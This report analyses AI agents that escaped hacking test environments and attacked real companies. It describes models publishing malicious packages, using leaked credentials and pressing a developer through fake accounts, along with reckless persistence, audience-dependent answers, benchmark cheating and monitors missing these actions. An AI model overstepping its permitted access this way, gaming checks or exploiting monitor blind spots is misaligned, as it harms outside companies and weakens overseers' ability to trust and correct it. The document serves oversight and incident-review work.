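The seven harmful runs came from a search of 481 million transcripts, a rate of about one in 69 million. Most of those transcripts probably recorded other kinds of work, so the rate doesn't show how often Claude attacks real systems when a hacking exercise goes wrong. A better estimate would need the number of exercises in which the connection was open and Claude had run out of ways to solve the task.

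A search of a developer's own files may also miss incidents in other organisations' tests. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported one from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic assessed that case separately and does not count it among the four.

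### What the models did

| Model | What happened | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to abandon the task, then broke into an outside machine | It used up its allowance of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
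| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down, so it searched nearby machines and broke into an outside company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The harm from the Mythos 5 incident could have been much worse. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, and the package registry removed the malicious one within an hour. Anthropic still considers this the most worrying case because of how far the model went to publish the package. It tried to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account, and when that failed, it found another way to register.

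Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or a live monitor had time to step in. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, hidden their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On July 30 Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic reasoned that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, because the prompts stated that the models were offline. It judged what the models believed mostly from their written reasoning.

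By September 9 the company had reached a harsher view. It wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own account, and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. It now found two forms of misalignment, *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*. Biased reasoning means reading evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness is a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

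The transcripts had not changed between the two reports, and most of the new evidence came from experiments on them. In one experiment on the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic showed other copies of the model the result of each action, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1 percent of them as real. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but usually did not do so during the task.

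Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. If the model had been acting on a sincere belief that it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made it stop more often. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent of replays, the same as without those signs. The model reliably avoided its original route only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

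The model's answers also varied with the audience. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether the model's actions could do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 percent of answers. The figure rose to 27 percent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Results from tools that try to interpret the model's internal activity also suggested unstated doubts, but these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

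The experiments also cast doubt on the July report's most reassuring finding, that the newest of the three models, a research model, had stopped as soon as it realised its target was real. Anthropic replayed the run from that point, for up to ten more actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays, so its original decision may have been luck. However, it gave up in every replay in which the instructions offered a penalty-free way to abandon the task soon after its target had disappeared. The original test offered no such option, so part of the fault lay in the test's design.

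Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. In the original conditions, it acted against the company's site in about 69 percent of replays. More evidence that the business was real made almost no difference, but a notice saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. In the September report, a closer reading of the same transcript changed the explanation of what caused the damage and added that the model had deleted a user's account, which the July report had not mentioned.

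Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the people who configured the tests had sealed them properly, and The Next Web calls the incidents a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate model failures. However, the open connection explains only how the models reached real companies, not why Mythos 5 carried on after so many signs that the companies were real.

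The experiments also have limits. A replay starts partway through a run, so the model may be continuing harmful behaviour already in the transcript. Other AI models graded most of the answers, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. The day after publishing the report, the company also corrected two details, including the number of outside systems the research model had entered, from several to one.

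Anthropic could replay the runs only because it still had working copies of the models. A company that had kept only the transcripts could reread a model's reasoning but could not test whether that reasoning had driven the model's actions.

The transcripts are also useful for testing newer models. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23 percent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 percent, and Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the research model's decision point. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and the two newer models did so in about a third. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise they are being tested.

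### Newer monitors on the old runs

Anthropic also tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The safeguard closest to a routine rescan was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the run. It looks mainly for sabotage but should also catch unusually reckless behaviour. It would have flagged the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation and flagged only about 1 percent of the actions.

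When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions in the Mythos 5 run. But an agent's reasoning sometimes helps a monitor detect harm. In the research model's case, the actions alone gave little sign of harm, and the monitor caught the incident because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, at up to twice the cost, and review any run that either version flagged.

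The amount of work that would create is hard to estimate, because Anthropic ran these tests on transcripts it already knew were harmful. The tests therefore do not show how often the monitor would flag harmless transcripts. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts, reviewers would have about 48,000 false alarms to read.

The other safeguards act while the model is working. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic probably built them with cases like these in mind, so this result is weaker evidence of how well they work. The filter that stops dangerous agent actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. Anthropic concluded that the filter would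 have prevented harm in the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 cases.

Claude Fable 5's filters against misuse for hacking would have blocked all three runs, mostly for reasons unrelated to the open connection. They triggered near the start because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the actions, the filters flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each run, including many from before the model reached the internet. That sensitivity is useful for stopping a customer who wants help with an attack, but it would make the filters almost worthless for searching old tests, because they would probably flag most of the 141,006 runs, including harmless ones.

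### Why nobody caught the runs sooner

The first three incidents went unnoticed because nobody had looked for them. Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Once staff started looking, they found all three in about a day, so a lack of good detectors did not cause the delay. Both companies had relied on the assumption that the tests were sealed, rather than on a stored "safe" verdict that could go out of date.

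Companies may also have a reason not to recheck old transcripts. The Next Web points out that legal duties to report serious AI incidents begin only when a company knows about one. A company that never reads its old transcripts therefore has less to report. Requiring companies to review high-risk tests within a set time would remove that advantage.

The January run stayed hidden for longer because the July search missed its file, so running a better detector on the same 141,006 runs would not have found it. A company can guard against this by keeping a separate list of every test it starts, for example from its billing or scheduling records, and comparing it with the transcripts in the search. It should explain any test without a matching transcript before announcing that its review is complete.

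A better detector would fix only one of these failures, a monitor's misjudgement. That misjudgement appeared only in Anthropic's later experiment and does not seem to have hidden any of the four incidents at the time. Anthropic's staff also made much the same mistake in July, when they took the model's statements about the simulation as good evidence of what it believed. A human reviewer who reads the same persuasive reasoning as the monitor is not a fully independent check on it.

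### What Meta and Google disclosed

Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests by Irregular. In early August, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet, broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Irregular said this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

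Google's case became public in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google confirmed the details and that the models took no information. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, also attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by the testing partner.

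TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping the incident quiet for months. If that is right, the delay was in disclosing the incident as well as detecting it, but it is unclear when Google found out. Anthropic wrote that Irregular did not know about the open connection until late July. If Google's case had the same cause, Irregular probably did not understand it in May.

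In both cases, the press reported the break-in before the company publicly confirmed it. Confirming one incident doesn't show that a company has looked for others. Anthropic's account is easier to judge because it gives the number of runs in each search, the method and what the first search missed.

The shared supplier could also help developers find such cases faster. Irregular would have known which customers had used its exercises, much as Cisco knows which computers have looked up a file that it later reclassifies as malware. When one customer discovers a fault in a test, the supplier can tell the others to recheck their runs. Anthropic publicly encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews, but a public appeal doesn't identify which tests a company should check first.

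### METR's investigation

By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. Its initial eight-week term should have ended by early November, unless the two organisations extended it or METR started later. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

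METR has published other work on this summer's incidents and on Anthropic that is easy to confuse with this investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) covers the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and appeared on August 26, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses part of that report based on the report alone, without access to the incident transcripts.

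A third publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that material had been redacted. If Anthropic has similar rights to redact the incident report, readers may again have to take some of the reasoning on trust.

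METR could add most to Anthropic's account of the January incident. Anthropic made only a preliminary assessment, judging the incident no more severe than the others partly because the model had repeatedly tried to give up. METR can also test whether an analysis by someone other than the models' developer supports the September diagnosis. Its access to a wider range of transcripts may be just as valuable, since preparing files for METR has already turned up one set that Anthropic's own search had missed.

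## What should a better monitor change about past decisions on agents?

When a new monitor flags a run that an old one cleared, the developer should reopen every decision that relied on the old verdict and is still in force. The developer can suspend an agent's permissions or correct a benchmark score within a day, but may be unable to remove the run's influence from a model that has already trained on it. Rechecking only the runs behind current decisions takes far less work than rechecking everything, though it can miss harm to outsiders. Someone else should check the developer's work, because the developer benefits from finding nothing wrong.

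### A run, a model version and a deployment

A verdict on a run covers what one agent did on one occasion. A verdict on a model version covers what the model tends to do across many runs. A verdict on a deployment also covers the model's permissions, safeguards and users. A changed verdict on a run is new evidence about the model version and the deployment, but it is not enough to decide the verdict on either.

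Suppose a new monitor finds that an agent used a stolen password in one of 1,000 test runs. That run was harmful whatever happened in the other 999. To judge the model version, the developer has to put the model back in the same situation many times, because a single run can mislead. Anthropic's research model, for example, stopped its attack in the original run but rarely did so in replays.

The verdict on a deployment can also differ from the verdict on the model. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and its released products have filters that the tests lacked. A developer could reasonably decide that a model is reckless and still let it answer customers' questions with no access to other systems. Letting the same model work unsupervised on the company's servers would be much harder to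 justify.

### Which decisions to reopen

Six kinds of decision can rest on an old "safe" verdict. In the table, "practice" marks a step that a developer or evaluator has already taken in a similar case, and "inference" marks a step that follows from the evidence but for which this report cites no such precedent.

| Decision | What a changed verdict should reopen | What nobody can undo | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
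| Permissions | Suspend or narrow them until new tests are complete | Actions the agent has already taken | Practice |
| Release | Repeat the tests behind it, then add safeguards or withdraw the model if necessary | Past use, and copies of a downloadable model | Inference |
| Training data | Remove the run, fix the environment that produced it and roll back recent training | The effect on older models, short of retraining them | Practice |
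| Benchmark score | Rescore or repeat the run | Choices that people made using the old score | Practice |
| Risk assessment | Publish a dated revision | Decisions that readers made in the meantime | Practice |
| Silence towards people harmed | Tell them | The time they lost | Practice |

Permissions should come first because suspending them is quick and easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff were using for long tasks until it failed in new ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems in August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal hacking tests.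 OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

A release is harder to reverse. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or add a filter, but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. It can still check whether its release tests would catch the behaviour now. Anthropic, for example, had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, but has since added one to its pre-release tests. A developer that adds such a test should also run it on the models it has already released, since the old results no longer show that those models are safe in that situation.

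For training data, the developer needs to know whether the flagged run went into training and whether the environment that produced it is still in use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a problem the company caught early. In February 2026, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

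Six months later, the same remedy could mean discarding half a year of work. It is more realistic to test the current model for the behaviour and train against it, though this may reduce the problem without removing its cause. Fixing the environment is still worthwhile. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards models could earn by cheating. It returned the flagged environments to use only after fixing them.

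Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were vulnerable to cheating, to test how much such environments matter. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. It did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. This is good evidence that a large amount of flawed training can do serious damage, but weak evidence about the effect of one bad run among millions.

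Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Past dismissals are stored verdicts too, and they would be a good place to start a recheck because a monitor has already flagged the items and there are far fewer of them than cleared runs.

Anyone harmed by an agent should hear about it as soon as a reviewer has confirmed what happened, even if the developer has not yet worked out why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic has notified everyone affected by its four incidents. A company that learns after six months that an agent took its password can still change it, but may have deleted the logs that would show what else the agent did.

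### Benchmark scores that changed

A benchmark score adds up verdicts on many runs, so evaluators can correct it when they discover that an agent cheated. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, found that the ForgeCode agent had downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in its own instructions. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those trials to zero. It removes the whole submission if the submitter altered the benchmark or gave the agent answers. An AI judge now reads every passing trial, and submitters can challenge its findings.

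Giving a run zero is simpler than repeating it without the loophole, but the two methods can produce very different scores. IQuest-Coder-V1 first scored 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Researchers then found that in 24.4 percent of its runs, the model looked in the project's history to copy the answer. Claw Times gives the corrected score as 76.2 percent. If every run that copied had passed, giving those runs zero would have lowered the score to 57 percent. The much smaller drop suggests that the model could solve many of those tasks without copying, or had failed them despite copying.

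A score of zero shows that the agent did not earn the point. To learn what the agent can do honestly, evaluators need to repeat the task with the original model in a sealed environment. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that removes the later project history and blocks network access, which closes two of the routes that agents have used to find answers.

Rechecking old logs does not always change a score by much. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search transcripts it had collected for other purposes. CAISI gave the tool a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark and a general category for anything else. The tool found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five of 498 SWE-bench tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the bug. Giving those tasks zero would lower its score by one percentage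 point. People confirmed each case of successful cheating, but CAISI cautions that the tool may have missed others.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the hidden flag in at least one of 40 hacking challenges, and none succeeded. o4-mini edited test files eight times, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores them before grading. These attempts don't affect the scores, but an agent's attempt to tamper with its tests is useful evidence to the developer about its behaviour. A judge that reads only passing trials, as Terminal-Bench's does, is therefore suitable for correcting scores but not for rechecking safety verdicts.

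A recheck can also raise scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, such as tests that did not properly check the result. After they fixed the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, while their ranking stayed almost the same. An evaluator who looks only for undeserved passes would miss faults that lower scores.

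Sometimes the evaluator has to abandon the benchmark. According to Claw Times, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after an audit found flawed tests in 59.4 percent of the problems it examined. By then, engineers had used such scores to choose models, and investors had used them to justify valuations.

### Risk assessments that rely on monitoring

Changing a run's verdict from safe to harmful adds a harmful run to the risk assessment's count and suggests that the old monitor missed more than the developer thought.

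Suppose a developer's monitor flagged nine serious cases and the developer believed it caught 90 percent of them. That implies ten cases in total, one of them missed. If later tests show that the monitor catches only 60 percent, the same nine flags imply 15 cases, six of them missed. The developer needs to revise its estimate even before it finds the five additional cases. But it should first test the old monitor on a larger set of known cases, because one newly flagged run is not enough to establish the lower rate.

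In METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

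If a rating is low mainly because capability is limited, one missed run may not change it. As its models become more capable, the developer will have to rely more on monitoring, and each missed run will matter more. Meanwhile, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

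In May 2026, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which Anthropic was expected to revise. An appendix explains the differences, and METR promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion. A developer that changes a risk rating because of a new monitor could likewise publish both the old and new ratings and explain the difference.

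### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Revising an assessment is easier if the developer knows which conclusions depend on which evidence. A *safety case* shows these dependencies in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It links a claim, such as "the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack", through a chain of reasoning to evidence such as test results.

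Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Two of its claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment. A newly flagged run could weaken the first claim by revealing worse behaviour, and the second by revealing a gap in monitoring.

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which stay linked to current data after the developer writes them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that these cases connect claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. Software then helps people revise the argument as the system changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a safety case about cyberattacks.

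Applied to monitoring, the method might work as follows:

1. The developer claims that its agents rarely try to enter outside systems, and records the monitor version and the runs that support the claim.
2. It sets limits, such as no confirmed break-ins and a detection rate of at least 90 percent on known cases.
3. An upgraded monitor flags an old run, and a reviewer confirms the break-in.
4. The software marks the claim as unsupported, along with every conclusion and permission that depends on it.
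5. People decide whether to repair the argument, restrict the agent or withdraw it.

If the developer judges an agent only by the number of break-ins the monitor has found, a monitor that misses all of them will make the agent look perfectly safe. The developer therefore has to measure the monitor's detection rate separately, for example by mixing transcripts of known break-ins into the ones it reviews.

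Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. In aviation and other safety-critical industries, engineers maintain the safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can otherwise become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. An example would be a safety case that keeps an old "safe" verdict after a better monitor has contradicted it.

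Other proposals rely on a timetable. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) suggests that companies produce safety cases at set milestones and use them to update their safety policies. Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

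A timetable makes reviews harder to forget, but a wrong claim could stand for almost six months before the next one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the evidence for its risk assessments, so a newly flagged run could count as evidence. An immediate review after a major monitor upgrade would also be sensible, even before the new monitor has flagged anything.

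### Three policies and one old run

After upgrading a monitor, a developer can recheck every stored run, recheck only the runs that support a decision still in force, or use the new monitor only on future runs. A made-up case shows how the results differ.

In January, a developer tests version 3 of its agent on 500 programming tasks. In one run, the agent can't solve the task, so it finds a password in a public file, logs in to another company's server and copies the solution. It writes that the server is part of the test, and the old monitor clears the run. Version 3 scores 310 out of 500, or 62 percent.

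The developer releases version 3 in February and lets it work on internal servers without asking for approval. In March the developer states in a published risk report that no test agent has entered an outside system. In April it uses the January run to train version 4, which it releases in June. A better monitor becomes available in July.

Suppose the developer has 20 million stored runs, and 200,000 of them support current decisions. Reading one run costs 4 cents, the new monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each flag.

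| | Recheck everything | Recheck runs behind current decisions | Future runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old runs to read | 20 million | 200,000 | 0 |
| Computing cost | $800,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| False alarms | About 2,000 | About 20 | 0 |
| Time spent on false alarms | About 670 hours | About 7 hours | 0 |
| Finds the January run? | Yes | Yes | No |

Both forms of recheck lead to the same response to this run. A reviewer confirms the break-in, and that same day the developer makes version 3 ask for approval again. The developer also tells the other company, which changes the password and looks for further damage. If the developer gives the run zero, the benchmark score falls to 309 out of 500, or 61.8 percent. The claim in the March report was false, so the developer publishes a correction.

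The developer then replays the run from the point where the agent found the password, 200 times with each version. Suppose version 3 logs in 60 times and version 4 logs in 70 times. Both versions misbehave in about a third of replays, and the gap between them is small enough to be chance, so the replays do not show that training on the January run made version 4 worse. The developer should restrict what both versions can reach, remove the run from future training data and consider whether a filter is enough to keep both on the market.

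It should also look at what version 3 did unsupervised on the internal servers during the five months between February and July. It cannot undo that work, the break-in, or the training of version 4.

If the developer uses the new monitor only on future runs, version 3's permissions, the score and the risk report all stay the same in July, and the other company does not hear about the break-in. The monitor may later catch one of the agents doing something similar, which could prompt the developer to review past runs. Skipping the smaller recheck saves $8,000 and a day of a reviewer's time, which seems too little to justify skipping it at a company that releases powerful agents.

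Rechecking only the runs that support current decisions could miss runs that affected other companies. If the developer had retired version 3 and never used the January run in training, the run might support no current decision, but the other company would still need to know about it. Anthropic's fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and such a policy could easily leave out runs by early versions. The developer should therefore also recheck any run that could have reached an outside system. If there were another 400,000 of these, rechecking them would cost an extra $16,000 and produce about 40 more false alarms.

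The policy also depends on good records of which runs support which decisions. Rechecking everything removes that need, and is worth the effort when the old monitor had a general flaw, such as treating an agent's claim to be in a simulation as true, because that flaw could have affected the verdict on any run. A lightweight first filter can reduce the work, as it did in Anthropic's largest search.

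No developer appears to have published a comparison of these policies, so the preference for the middle policy, with the addition for outsiders, is an inference from the policies' drawbacks and the known incidents. Anthropic's response in 2026 combined all three approaches. It first ran monitors on recent internal tests and found configuration mistakes that its models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. It later searched far more widely. For future runs, it built a live monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

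Anthropic also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task has a solution. Prompts should include an instruction not to use the internet, instead of a statement that the agent has no access. These changes may prevent new incidents, but they cannot correct a verdict people already rely on.

### Who should do the rechecking

The developer is in the best position to recheck its own agents because it has the transcripts, old copies of the models for replays and staff who know how the tests worked. But a changed verdict can delay a release, embarrass the company or expose it to a lawsuit, so its staff have an incentive to dismiss flags. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed flags even on training environments, where nobody outside the company was likely to complain.

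Using another AI model does not remove the conflict if the developer built that model too. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment. The review may catch mistakes, but Claude could share the blind spots of the models it is assessing.

Outside reviewers face practical limits. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face left more than a thousand very long transcripts, and METR (2026) had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". METR's data was also missing some of the attacking agents' communication. METR and Redwood Research, another independent reviewer, could not rule out that the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol was lying, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. OpenAI has since revised its account and now traces the incident to May, seven weeks before the break-in.

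Closer access for outside evaluators could help. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. Anthropic can still keep some evidence secret if it says the material could help competitors, as it did with METR's November assessment of its AI-driven research.

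Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this kind of arrangement is not real oversight, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. The last point is the most serious for rechecking old verdicts, because a reviewer is most useful when the company would prefer to stop looking. A legal right of access would solve this problem, but even without one, six people with good access can find mistakes that nobody outside the company would otherwise see.

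Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so even an independent auditor has no agreed standard to apply. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself. Anthropic did this with the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can test their own monitors on it. Publication is less suitable for transcripts that contain customers' data or working attack methods.

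monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims about its monitors. These include whether the monitors cover every internal use of agents, whether they would detect an agent operating without permission, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted.

The same approach would suit old verdicts, although this is an inference. The developer would run the new monitor. The outside evaluators would hold a complete list of past runs, slip in transcripts of known incidents, and read a random sample of what the monitor cleared. They would also review every flag the developer wanted to dismiss. In the example, rechecking the runs behind current decisions produced only about 20 false alarms, so even a small team could read them all.
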